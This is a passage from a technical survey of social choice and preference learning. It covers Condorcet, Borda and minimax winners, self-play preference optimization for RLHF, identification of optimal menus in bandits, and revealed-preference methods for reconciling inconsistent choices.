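Item 1 is the Condorcet winner. Item 3 has by far the best average margin, which makes it the *Borda winner*, the item that does best against a randomly chosen opponent. No correct full ranking exists, because items 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle. The optimal pair is {1, 2}, which leaves out the Borda winner.

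The margins alone do not determine the optimal pair. Suppose they stayed the same, but customers declined {9, 10} 8% of the time and every other pair 10% of the time. Then {9, 10} would be the optimal pair, but the Condorcet and Borda winners would not change. Data that record only which item won cannot distinguish this case from the original. The weak condition rules out this case because item 9 would have a valuation of 0.46 beside item 10 but 0.30 beside item 1.

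The Borda winner has practical advantages. A learner can estimate an item's Borda score by pairing it with random opponents, which turns the task into an ordinary bandit problem. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that a Borda winner always exists, while the web search dataset MSLR-WEB10k has no Condorcet winner, and that the Borda winner is less sensitive to estimation errors. In the preference matrix, item 1 is the Condorcet winner only because it beats item 2 by 47% to 45%. A difference of this size reaches two standard errors only after roughly 8,500 choices between the two items.

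But the Borda winner depends on which other items are available. If only items 1, 2, 3 and 10 remained, item 1 would have an average margin of 0.123 and item 3 only 0.117, so the Borda winner would change even though no customer's choice between any two items had changed. The Condorcet winner would still be item 1. This dependence is also why the learner that averaged over random menus chose Digital Camera.

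### When no item beats all the others

If every item loses to some other item, no single choice is safe from a challenge. A lottery can be. Write M(a, b) for the margin of a over b. A *minimax winner* is a set of probabilities $p_a$, one for each item, such that

$$\sum_a p_a\, M(a, b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every item } b.$$

On average, an item drawn from this lottery does at least as well against b as b does against it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists two other names for this idea, the *von Neumann winner* and the *maximal lottery*.

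A minimax winner always exists. This follows from applying von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which two players each pick an item and the first player's payoff is the margin of their item over the other player's. By the theorem, each player has a lottery that secures the value of the game, which is zero because both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss.

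In rock-paper-scissors, every margin is 1. Against paper, the lottery wins when it draws scissors and loses when it draws rock, so scissors must be at least as likely as rock. Similarly, paper must be at least as likely as scissors against rock, and rock at least as likely as paper against scissors. All three must therefore have probability 1/3. The cycle among B, C and D in $Q_3$ has the same solution because its three margins are also equal.

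The result is less intuitive when the margins in a three-item cycle are unequal, because each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.6, the lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. B gets the largest share because its win over C offsets C's win over A, which has the widest margin.

A lottery is unnecessary when there is a Condorcet winner, because the minimax winner then puts all its probability on that item (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). In the ten-item matrix, the Condorcet winner is item 1.

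### Self-play preference optimization

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is a standard way of training AI systems on human judgements. The developer fits a *reward model*, which scores each possible output, and then trains the system's *policy* (its rule for choosing what to do) to produce outputs with high scores. Scores imply a ranking of outputs, so no reward model can represent a cycle.

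Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy towards the minimax winner without a reward model. Their method, *self-play preference optimization*, repeats four steps:

1. Sample several outputs from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge, which can be a person or a program, to compare them in pairs.
3. Give each output a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins.
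4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward depends on the current policy. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Counting ties as half a win, rock wins 45% of comparisons, paper 65% and scissors 40%, so the policy shifts towards paper. Once paper is common, scissors has the highest reward, and later rock does. The policy can keep cycling through the three moves, but its average over time approaches one third for each move.

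Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy against itself is enough. One side's margin is the negative of the other's, so two policies that start out identical receive the same rewards and remain identical. After T updates, the average policy falls short of the minimax winner by at most 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the regret of the underlying learning algorithm. This bound tends to zero if the algorithm's average regret does. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the usual 1/√T.

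The experiments compared self-play with a reward model that received new comparisons throughout training, a stronger baseline than the usual model fitted once. In one test, three groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly across different group sizes, while the reward model typically led the policy to choose a single option. In another test, the preferences over a simulated four-legged robot's walking direction were circular, and self-play led the robot to cover all directions during training.

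Self-play also learned at least as efficiently as the reward model when a true reward function determined the preferences. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's answers at random, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out such errors, while self-play used each answer directly. All the comparisons came from programmed rules, so the experiments show that self-play can handle cycles, but they don't show how often cycles in human judgements are strong enough to matter.

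Swamy and colleagues treat the existence of a reward function as equivalent to a total order, which is correct for a finite list of outputs but not for policies that involve chance. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes an agent that ranks any policy with some chance of an unacceptable event below every policy with none. Its preferences are complete and transitive, yet no reward function expresses them. So preferences that no reward function fits do not necessarily contain a cycle.

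### Later work on language models

Swamy and colleagues did not test their method on language models. At about the same time, Munos and co-authors applied the same idea to language models with *Nash learning from human feedback*. This method uses a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, treats the predictions as payoffs in a game between two policies, and trains towards the game's equilibrium. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, several newer methods take this approach.

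Some recent work questions whether the minimax winner is the right target for a divided population. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner and the minimax winner never picks B. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split evenly between two options, where a small error in a reward model can mean that half the people never get the option they prefer. The minimax winner does not solve this problem, because every lottery over the two options qualifies when the split is exactly even, and a 51% majority is enough for its option to be chosen every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes *population-proportional alignment*, in which the policy's mix of responses should reflect the sizes of the groups.

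*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. As a simple illustration, suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.3 and C beats A by 0.1. Scores that put A 0.2 above both B and C account for part of these margins. The rest is a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3. A learner could use the scores where they account for most of the data and use a lottery only for the rest.

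*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* applies the equilibrium to comparisons between AI agents, where combined judgements can form cycles even if each judge is consistent.

### A lottery for one person

A lottery can give different groups in a population their turn, but it is a stranger way to choose for one person. Someone whose choices among three flats form a cycle will live in only one of them, and whichever flat the lottery picks, they would choose one of the others over it. Choosing at random also seems to ignore the reasons that produced the cycle.

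One reply is that every definite recommendation has the same defect, and the lottery at least doesn't favour any of the three. This defence is weak for a one-time choice but stronger for repeated choices, where the lottery provides variety. For example, it would be normal for a music service to play each of three songs a third of the time.

The reply assumes, however, that people judge a mixture by averaging their judgements of its parts. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. Of two policies for a self-driving car, A is comfortable and B is fast, and 60% of people prefer A. Averaging predicts that only 45% would prefer an even mixture of the two to A, since half the time the mixture is A itself, which counts as a 50% tie, and half the time it is B, which 40% prefer. But in the example, a majority prefers the mixture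 to either policy because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. The numbers are illustrative, but Bhatia and colleagues report a similar pattern in their user study.

This strengthens the case for mixtures when the mixture is itself a compromise, as it can be in driving, but not in the example of the flats, because nobody can live in an average of the three. Bhatia and colleagues suggest asking people to compare options on each criterion separately, then looking for a mixture that does acceptably well on every criterion. In their study, mixtures found this way did better on people's overall preferences than the minimax winner.

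## What each condition lets a learner identify

*Identification* concerns what can be inferred about people from a learner's data, which is different from regret, the learner's loss from the sets it offers. A learner that happens to start with the optimal set can offer it in every round and incur no regret, but it will collect no data on how people respond to any other set.

A feature of preferences is identified if no two preferences that differ in it could produce the same data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, write this in general form. Let S be any possibility that the learner's assumptions allow, here a full set of valuations P(a|s). Let λ(S) be the data that S would produce, and θ(S) the feature of interest. The feature is identified if, for all possibilities S and S′,

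$$\lambda(S) = \lambda(S') \;\Rightarrow\; \theta(S) = \theta(S').$$

"Data" here means what the learner would know if it could repeat the same offers forever, so we can ignore random error. If a feature is not identified, the data may still narrow it down to an *identification region*, the set of values consistent with the data and the assumptions.

The definition applies to one feature at a time, so a learner may identify s* without identifying the valuations on every menu. What it can identify also depends on which menus it offers, and keeping regret low restricts that choice. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) reports that, in experiments where treating one person affects others, independent random sampling helps the estimates but may explore good options too little to keep regret low.

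### When pairwise choices recover a whole preference

Identification is easiest for a researcher who can choose the menus freely and is willing to offer poor ones. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of items and requires him to choose one from each. Bob's preference is complete and continuous. Continuity means that if he strictly prefers x to y, he also strictly prefers anything close enough to x to anything close enough to y. His preference doesn't have to be transitive, so it may contain cycles.

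After each choice, Alice picks some preference that fits everything Bob has done so far. Chambers and colleagues prove that her estimates converge to Bob's preference under three assumptions:

1. The items form a space in which one item can be close to another, such as bundles of goods or lotteries.
2. Alice considers only *locally strict* preferences: whenever x is at least as good as y, there are items as close as you like to x and y of which the first is strictly better. The class of preferences she considers includes Bob's and is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.
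3. The items Alice uses come arbitrarily close to every possible item, and she eventually offers every pair of the items she uses.

Alice can pick any fitting preference from the class at each stage, because all such sequences of estimates have the same limit.

There are two ways to define "fitting". If Bob takes x from {x, y}, he may prefer x, or he may be indifferent and have picked x because he had to pick something. Under *strong rationalization*, Alice's estimate must rank x strictly above y. Under *weak rationalization*, it only has to rank x at least as high. The theorem uses the weak version, which is more cautious but allows indifference among all items to fit any choices. Local strictness excludes that preference. Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference and identification*, also finds that preferences become much harder to recover when people reveal only some of the items they would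 have been happy to take.

Strong rationalization doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert's earlier version, *Preference Identification* (2017), shows that Alice's estimates can strongly rationalize every choice so far and still approach total indifference, because finitely many choices don't constrain her estimates enough between the items she has tested.

The later version has a simple example of how estimates can go wrong. Suppose Bob is choosing between amounts of cake from 0 to 1 and always prefers more, but Alice only offers him positive amounts. She could estimate that he is indifferent between no cake and the whole cake, with utility falling steeply to a minimum at some tiny amount and rising from there. This fits his choices as long as the minimum lies below every amount she has tested. As she tests smaller amounts, she can move the minimum closer to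 zero, and in the limit she estimates that Bob is indifferent between no cake and any amount of it. Each estimate is locally strict but the limit is not, so the class of locally strict preferences is not closed.

Alice can avoid such estimates by assuming that Bob likes having more. According to the earlier version, for bundles of goods, she only needs to assume under strong rationalization that more is never worse. Under weak rationalization, she has to assume that more of every good is strictly better.

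#### Allowing for mistakes

Chambers and colleagues also allow Bob to make mistakes. Alice draws the pairs at random, and Bob takes the item he prefers with probability above 1/2. She estimates his preference as the one that the fewest of his choices contradict. If Bob follows his true preference 80% of the time, his choices contradict it 20% of the time. They contradict a candidate that disagrees with the true preference on a tenth of all pairs 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the time. Alice does not need to know how often Bob makes mistakes, and the rate may differ from pair to pair.

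This version also requires that Alice almost never draws a pair that Bob is indifferent between. If he takes x 60% of the time, he could prefer x and sometimes make mistakes, or he could be indifferent and lean towards x out of habit. The data are the same in both cases, so a model with many ties is only partially identified.

Identification does not determine how much data a learner needs, and the amount can be large. For lotteries over three prizes, with Bob's accuracy always some fixed amount above 1/2, halving the permitted error multiplies the sample size in the guarantee by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, though the guarantee may be very pessimistic.

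#### From lotteries to products

These theorems do not apply directly to a short list of products, because no product is arbitrarily close to another and so no preference is locally strict. But a short list is easier, because Alice can offer Bob each pair many times. If there are no ties, his majority choices show how he compares every two items. For 20 items, that takes 190 pairs.

The preference a learner recovers depends on her assumption that the minority choices are mistakes. She would conclude that the advisor from the first section has a cyclic preference and makes mistakes a third of the time, when the advisor actually follows a transitive ranking each day.

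Reversals also can't occur when the learner offers only pairs. A learner with three or more slots to fill has to handle reversals, and it can't practically offer every menu.

### How the weak condition identifies the optimal set

Under the weak condition, the learner can identify s* because it can rule out menus it has never offered. Suppose an untested menu were the optimal set. The weak condition implies that each of its items would be valued no higher there than on any other menu that contains it. The menu's total could therefore be at most the sum of the lowest valuations the learner has seen for each item. If that sum is below the total of a menu already offered, the untested menu can't be optimal.

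In the camera example, three of the 20 menus are enough:

- {Nikon, Canon, Sony} gives valuations of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, for a total of 0.90.
- {Nikon, Canon, Digital Camera} gives Digital Camera a valuation of 0.20.
- {Nikon, Shoes, Keyboard} gives Shoes and Keyboard valuations of 0.01 each.

If any menu other than {Nikon, Canon, Sony} were optimal, its total could be at most 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.85, which is below 0.90. This result depends on the choice of test menus. If the learner had seen Digital Camera only beside Shoes and Keyboard, where its valuation is 0.83, it could not have ruled out {Nikon, Canon, Digital Camera} without offering that menu.

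The learner can also estimate the valuations on s* very precisely, since the number of rounds in which Yang and colleagues' algorithm offers anything else grows only with log T. After 90,000 offers of s*, the standard error of Sony's valuation would be about 0.0014. The learner needs a separate tally for s*, because the algorithm's running average mixes results from all menus, and results from other menus can only raise the expected average for a member of s*.

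The learner knows only limits on the valuations in other menus. Nikon's valuation is at least 0.35 everywhere, and an outsider that replaces Sony must have a valuation below 0.25. On a menu of three outsiders, the only limit is that their valuations total less than 0.90. The identification region therefore gets wider as a menu shares fewer items with s*.

### Two environments that look the same

The following two environments have the same optimal set but opposite rankings of the outsiders. There are six items, A to F, and menus hold three. A, B and C have valuations of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 on every menu. The outsiders' valuations depend on how many of them are on the menu:

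| Menu | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | no outsiders | no outsiders |
| Two members and one outsider | outsider 0.10 | outsider 0.10 |
| Two or three outsiders | D 0.15, E 0.10, F 0.05 | D 0.05, E 0.10, F 0.15 |

Both environments satisfy the weak condition, and {A, B, C} is optimal in both. A learner that has offered {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, B, F} can prove that {A, B, C} is optimal, because if any other menu were optimal, its total could be at most 0.75. After that, the learner has no reason to offer anything but {A, B, C}.

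But those four menus look identical in both environments, so the learner cannot tell whether people like D more than F. Repeating the offers doesn't help. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the general point that if two possibilities produce the same distribution of data under one way of observing, further sampling that way cannot distinguish them.

Unlike this learner, Yang and colleagues' algorithm puts outsiders together on some menus in its early rounds, which gives it some evidence about D and F. With high probability, this stops once A and B have permanent places, because only one slot is then left for an outsider. After that, the algorithm learns nothing more about how D compares with F. Its indices can't be used to rank them either, because items left off the menu end up with nearly equal indices.

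To distinguish the environments, a learner has to offer a menu on which they differ, such as {A, D, F}. Yang and colleagues use the same principle to prove their lower bound on regret. If customers take at most one item, about 63 offers of this menu are typically enough to make the observed choices a thousand times as likely under the true environment as under the other. Each offer adds 0.35 to the regret, so 63 offers add about 22.

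Whether a learner should accept more regret to get better estimates depends on what the learner is for. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) treats minimizing regret and minimizing estimation error as separate goals. It calls a method *Pareto optimal* if no other method does at least as well on both and better on one. By that standard, a learner that accepts more regret for better estimates is not necessarily making a mistake.

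Both environments happen to have a total order, with A, B and C on top. A learner that assumed a total order would therefore learn no more from those four menus, but it would need fewer additional menus to learn the rest. Under a total order, offering {D, E, F} often enough reveals how the three compare on every menu, while under the weak condition it reveals only how they compare on that menu. D and F also appear together with A, with B and with C, and their order could differ on each of those menus. With 20 items and menus of ten, any two items share 43,758 menus. Trying every menu would identify all the valuations without any assumption, but the assumption was meant to make that search unnecessary.

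Not knowing about the outsiders does no harm until the set of available items changes. Suppose C sells out, and in a third environment D and F each have a valuation of 0.225 on {A, D, F}. That menu is now the best available, with a total of 0.80, but the learner cannot infer this from the four tested menus, where the highest total without C is 0.75. The weak condition held for the original six items but fails for the remaining five, because D has a higher valuation on the new optimal set than it does beside A and B.

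### The order inside the optimal set

The learner knows that Nikon beats Canon on the optimal set, but this order may not hold on other menus. As an earlier example showed, Canon can overtake Nikon when Shoes replaces Sony. The learner's knowledge of s* is consistent with either order on that menu.

The exception is a member that contributes at least half of the optimal set's total. No item can beat such a member on any menu, so the learner doesn't need to offer the other menus to know that people value it most wherever it appears.

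A learner can also infer little from the order about menus of a different size. The weak condition only compares menus of three, so it doesn't support the natural guess of Nikon and Canon if the page shrank from three slots to two.

### Is there still a preference to identify?

If a preference has to be a ranking, there is none to identify when the order of two items depends on what else is on the menu. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) write in *Recovering utility* that preferences "essentially are choices", because saying that someone prefers x to y means that they would choose x from the pair. When every menu holds three items, no pair is offered on its own, and which of two items does better can depend on the third.

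There is more to learn without a ranking than with one. With six items and menus of three, there are 60 valuations, and the learner can identify any of them by offering the right menu.

Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, address a similar problem with people who can't rank some of their options. If 60% of people choose x over y, the share who prefer x could be anything from 0 to 60%, since some or all of them may have had no preference and picked x for another reason. Outside information can narrow this range. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply their method to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races in which the order of candidates on the ballot varied by precinct. Ballot order is unlikely to be related to voters' preferences, so if it changes how many people vote for a candidate, some voters must have been unable to rank the candidates. In their data, ballot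 order had a noticeable but small effect on the range.

It is harder to say whether s* is itself part of anyone's preference. On one view, it is the stable part. The order of the items may change from menu to menu, but s* does not depend on what the learner offers, and its members do at least as well in every other menu. On the other view, s* is just a fact about behaviour, namely which menu people accept the most from.

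For a population of customers, the second view is more convincing. In the camera example, the learner adds up the acceptances, and {Nikon, Canon, Sony} gets the most because it serves three groups of customers. No customer chooses between menus, and one who wants a Nikon is equally happy with any menu that includes one. The optimal set is also stable only while the available items, the menu size and the learner's goal stay the same.

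The first view is more plausible for one person who chooses repeatedly, because s* then summarizes what that person tends to accept, though it doesn't explain why. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks whether inconsistent choices come from mistakes in pursuing one preference or from several preferences that a person follows deliberately. She looks for a small number of preferences that leave few choices unexplained. A learner that offers only s* can't use this approach, since choices from a single menu contain no reversals to explain. Its data are enough to decide what to offer, but not to determine whether the person would endorse those choices or be better off with something else.

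### The conditions compared

A total order lets a learner identify more about the items than the weak condition does, but possibly less about the menus, because the highest-ranked items don't always form the best menu. Models such as the multinomial logit avoid this problem only by assuming more than a total order.

Choice Bandits assumes that one item is the most likely choice on every menu that includes it. This condition allows the fastest search. A learner can rule out any item that appears on a menu where it isn't the most likely choice, so each menu of ten eliminates at least nine items. Three such menus are enough to find the best of 20 items.

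The table assumes that there are no ties and that the learner repeats each menu often enough to know its valuations.

| Condition | What is identified | From what data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | How any two items compare, on every menu | Menus that bring every two items together at least once | Valuations on untested menus, and so possibly the optimal set |
| One item best on every menu | That item | Menus on which every other item loses at least once | How the other items compare on untested menus, and which menu is optimal |
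| Weak optimal-set consistency | The optimal set, the valuations on it, and limits on valuations elsewhere | The optimal set, and enough other menus to rule out the rest | The order of the outsiders, and usually of the members, on untested menus |
| No condition | Valuations on the menus offered | Those menus; finding the optimal set takes all of them | Everything about untested menus |

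## Inferring a preference from choices that contradict each other

An adviser who recommends things to a person, or chooses for them, needs to know what the person prefers, whereas a learner that only has to fill a menu can stop once it has found the optimal set. Economists have proposed several ways to infer preferences from choices that fit no ranking, and these methods give different answers even on a small example.

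Suppose a person chooses one item from each of the eleven menus of two or more that x, y, z and w can form:

| The person chooses | From these menus |
|---|---|
| x | {x, y}, {x, w}, {x, y, z}, {x, y, w}, {x, y, z, w} |
| y | {y, z}, {y, w}, {y, z, w} |
| z | {x, z}, {z, w}, {x, z, w} |
| w | none |

The person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. When all three are on the menu, the person chooses x. Removing y therefore changes the choice from x to z. This violates alpha, so no ranking explains all eleven choices.

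### Keeping the largest consistent part of the data

The oldest of these methods treats a few choices as mistakes and finds the ranking that explains the rest. Houtman and Maks developed it in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (1985) for records of what shoppers bought and at what prices. They draw each purchase as a point, with an arrow to every other purchase that the shopper could have afforded at the time. A closed loop of arrows is a contradiction. Their algorithm finds the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no loops, or all such sets if several are equally small.

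The same idea works for menus. In the example, the choice from {x, y, z} puts x above z, while the choice from {x, z} puts z above x. The choices from {x, y, z, w} and {x, z, w} contradict each other in the same way. The two contradictions have no menu in common, so resolving both requires removing at least two choices. Removing the choices from {x, z} and {x, z, w} is enough, because the ranking x, y, z, w explains the other nine. No other ranking explains more than eight.

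An adviser who uses this method recommends x whenever it is available, even though the person chose z from both {x, z} and {x, z, w}.

The number of choices removed, here two out of eleven, is the *Houtman–Maks score*. Someone choosing at random can score this low. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) simulated random choices from these eleven menus. By their test, only a score below two is good evidence that the choices were based on a ranking.

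Real people often choose more consistently than the person in the example. Paola Manzini offered 277 members of an online knitting community all eleven menus of two or more dresses from a set of four knitted dresses. For 195 of them, a single ranking explained every choice. Of the other 82, 68% passed Akgün and Gerasimou's test. Across all 82, an average of 1.5 rankings tied for the best fit, and the median was one, so the method usually gives a single answer. Finding the best-fitting ranking is computationally hard in general, but Dean and Martin report an approach that takes less than a second in some previously infeasible cases.

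The result depends on how often each menu comes up, which is a drawback. Suppose the person faces {x, z} five times instead of once and takes z every time. The ranking x, y, z, w now leaves six choices unexplained, while y, z, x, w and z, x, y, w leave four each. The adviser would stop putting x first, although the person has only repeated an earlier choice.

### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

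*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks *a* above *b* only if the person never chooses *b* when *a* is available. A single such choice of *b* rules out the ranking, however often the person chooses *a* instead.

In the example, this gives:

- x above y, because the person takes y only from menus without x;
- y above z, because the person takes z only from menus without y;
- x, y and z above w, because the person never takes w;
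- no ranking of x and z, because the person takes z from {x, z} and x from {x, y, z}.

The relation is not transitive, since x is above y and y is above z but x is not above z. An adviser can still use it by never recommending an item when another item on the menu is above it. From {x, y, z} she recommends x, because x is above y and y is above z. From {x, z} she can recommend either. Adding y to the menu therefore rules out z, even though she would not recommend y itself.

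This adviser never tells the person that a choice was wrong, so if the person took b from a menu, the adviser ranks nothing on that menu above b. Bernheim and Rangel describe their relation as the most discerning one with this property. Also ranking x above z, for example, would overrule the choice of z from {x, z}.

They also prove that the relation has no cycles. Suppose a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a. Then the person could choose nothing from {a, b, c}, because each item would rank below another. This argument works only if a menu contains every item in the cycle. If the person had chosen only from pairs, the relation would contain a cycle, with x above y, y above z, and z above x.

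The same gap appears when all menus have the same size. Suppose menus hold three items, and a person takes a from {a, b, c}, b from {b, c, d}, c from {a, c, d} and d from {a, b, d}. The person never takes b when a is available, c when b is, d when c is, or a when d is, so the four items form a cycle. Any choice from {a, b, c, d} would break this cycle, but the learner can only offer three items at a time.

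Noise is a more serious problem. If the person takes w from {x, w} once by accident, the rule no longer ranks x above w, and no amount of later data restores that ranking. If customers choose each item on every menu at least occasionally, enough data would leave no item ranked above another. A learner could apply the rule to the most common choice from each menu, but it would then treat the other choices as mistakes.

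#### Which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel let the adviser disregard some choices if she can justify doing so. They separate the items from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Examples are the order in which the items appear and which one is the default.

Suppose the person chose z from both menus, {x, z} and {x, z, w}, when tired, but chose x from both when rested. An adviser who set aside the choices made when tired could rank x above z. She couldn't delete both menus, as Houtman and Maks do, because the theory requires every menu to keep at least one choice.

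It is often unclear which choices to set aside. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who chooses one option in advance but prefers another at the moment it pays off. Some would trust the advance choice because temptation did not distort it, while others would trust the later one because the person could then appreciate the reward properly. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone which view is right, so their framework lets the adviser keep both choices and leave the options unranked.

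### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that the person has a true preference that is complete and transitive, but makes mistakes. His method uses only choices from pairs. Write a ≽ b if a beats or ties with b. The *transitive core* ranks a at or above b if, for every item c,

$$c \succeq a \;\Rightarrow\; c \succeq b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b \succeq c \;\Rightarrow\; a \succeq c.$$

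Without ties, this means a stays above b if a beats b and no third item both beats a and loses to b. Such an item would be indirect evidence that b is better than a.

In the example, x beats y, but the core drops this comparison because z beats x and loses to y. It also drops y over z because of x, and z over x because of y. It keeps the comparisons with w because w beats nothing. The core therefore ranks x, y and z above w but does not rank them against each other, so the adviser can say only that the person should avoid w.

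Nishimura proves that with more than three items in all, his is the only rule that satisfies six requirements:

1. It never ranks a at or above b if the person always takes b from the pair.
2. It keeps every comparison that is not part of a cycle.
3. Renaming the items changes nothing except the names.
4. Reversing all the person's comparisons reverses the inferred ranking.
5. A comparison that survives in a large set of items also survives in any smaller set that contains both.
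6. A comparison that survives alongside each third item separately also survives when all the items are considered together.

Because of the first and third requirements, no such rule can rank x, y and z. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves the pairwise choices unchanged, so a rule that put x above y would also have to put y above z and z above x. By transitivity, y would then be at or above x, which the first requirement forbids because the person chooses x over y.

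The core can also be useful when every comparison is part of a cycle. Suppose a person compares every pair of ten items, numbered 1 to 10, and always chooses the higher number, except that they choose 1 over 10. The choice of 3 over 2 is then part of a cycle, because 2 beats 1, 1 beats 10 and 10 beats 3. But no item beats 3 and loses to 2, so the core keeps that choice. The core ranks items 9 down to 2 correctly and leaves out only 1 and 10. Houtman and Maks's method would remove just one of the 45 choices, 1 over 10, and rank all ten items.

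Nishimura's method works particularly well for people who miss small differences. Suppose someone always prefers more sugar in their coffee but can't taste a difference of one gram or less. They are indifferent between 3 and 3.5 grams. They are also indifferent between 3.5 and 4.2 grams, but they prefer 4.2 grams to 3. The core uses these comparisons with a third cup to rank 3.5 grams above 3, a preference the person has never shown directly. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the complete order if the options vary continuously and cover a wide enough range.

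### Why the three answers differ

| Method | Inferred ranking | Advice on {x, z} | Advice on {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman and Maks | x, y, z, w | x | x |
| Bernheim and Rangel | x over y, y over z, all over w | x or z | x |
| Nishimura | x, y and z over w | x or z | x, y or z |

Part of the difference comes from the data. The choices from pairs are symmetric across x, y and z, and only the choices from larger menus favour x. Nishimura's method does not use the larger menus, so it has no basis for ranking the three differently.

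The other two methods do use them, but differently. Houtman and Maks's method discards the two choices of z over x because the other choices outnumber them. Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, a single choice of z over x is enough to prevent x from being ranked above z, and a hundred such choices would have the same effect. Their method suits a person whose every choice deserves respect, while Houtman and Maks's suits a person who follows one ranking and occasionally slips.

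The transitive core is the most cautious of the three here, but not in every case. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is more cautious in the coffee example, where it leaves 3 and 3.5 grams unranked because the person may choose either.

### One preference with errors, or several preferences?

All three methods infer a single preference, but the person might have two, such as one for weekdays and one for weekends. Liang points out that Houtman and Maks's method can give the same score to someone who follows one ranking carelessly and someone who follows two rankings perfectly. The difference matters for prediction because deviations caused by a second preference will recur, while errors will be scattered.

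Her method charges a cost for each preference it attributes to the person, and chooses the number of preferences, K, that minimizes

$$c \cdot K + (\text{share of choices that none of the } K \text{ preferences explains}).$$

She illustrates it with diners who choose among ten main dishes. When frog legs are on the menu, diners take them as a sign of a good chef and favour dishes that are hard to prepare. Otherwise, they favour easy ones. They also make some errors. With three dishes on the menu, they choose their favourite 86% of the time. Nobody orders the frog legs. The share of choices that remains unexplained falls as follows:

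| Number of preferences | Unexplained choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.04% |

The second preference explains another 46% of choices, and the third only 3%. Two preferences are therefore best for any penalty c between about 0.03 and 0.46. A higher penalty gives a single preference, as Houtman and Maks assume. A penalty near zero gives six, as does an older method by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler that adds preferences until they explain every choice.

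Liang proves that a suitable cost recovers the true number of preferences with high probability, given enough data and preferences that differ enough. The right cost depends on the error rate, which the analyst doesn't know. But if a wide range of costs leads to the same answer, as it does here, that is evidence that errors are rare and the preferences distinct. Liang also revisits data on the milk purchases of 500 households. Crawford and Pendakur needed five preferences to explain all the data, and Liang shows how her method can identify some of the five as noise.

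Eleven choices are too few to tell a second preference from an error. In the four-item example, one ranking explains nine choices, and adding the ranking z, x, y, w explains the other two. Whether to add it depends entirely on how heavily the method penalizes a second ranking. Offering {x, z} and {x, z, w} again would help, because repeated choices of z should indicate a second preference rather than an error.

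Knowing the correct number of preferences isn't enough to identify them. The rankings x, z, y, w and y, z, x, w together also explain all eleven choices. In the first solution, both rankings put x above y, so an adviser could safely recommend x over y, but in this second solution only one ranking does. Liang proves that most sets of preferences have this problem. Her method can recover which choices the person's preferences would support, but identifying the preferences takes more information, such as the context in which each choice was made.

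Choices from pairs alone can't be used to count preferences. Two preferences are always enough to explain such choices, because any ranking puts one option in each pair first and its reverse puts the other first.

### When the person is indifferent

Another way to explain all eleven choices with a single preference and no mistakes is to treat x, y and z as tied and all better than w. The person can then choose any of the three that is on offer. This matches the transitive core's ranking but is a stronger claim, because it treats the three as equally good, while the core leaves them unranked.

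When a person has to pick one item, an observer can't distinguish a tie from a narrow preference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, designed an experiment in which people can choose several items at once. The items were six pairs of £10 gift cards, for shops, cafés and restaurants near the university. Each participant saw 50 menus of two, three or four items, and could select as many items from each menu as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random to decide the reward:

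- A participant who had selected every item received one of them at random, plus the full cash payment.
- A participant who had selected only some of the items now made a final choice. They received the item they chose, plus the full cash payment if they had selected it earlier and a smaller payment if they had not.

Selecting everything is risky for someone who prefers one of the items, because they may receive a worse one, but someone who is indifferent loses nothing by it. The smaller payment discourages people from leaving out an item they might want later.

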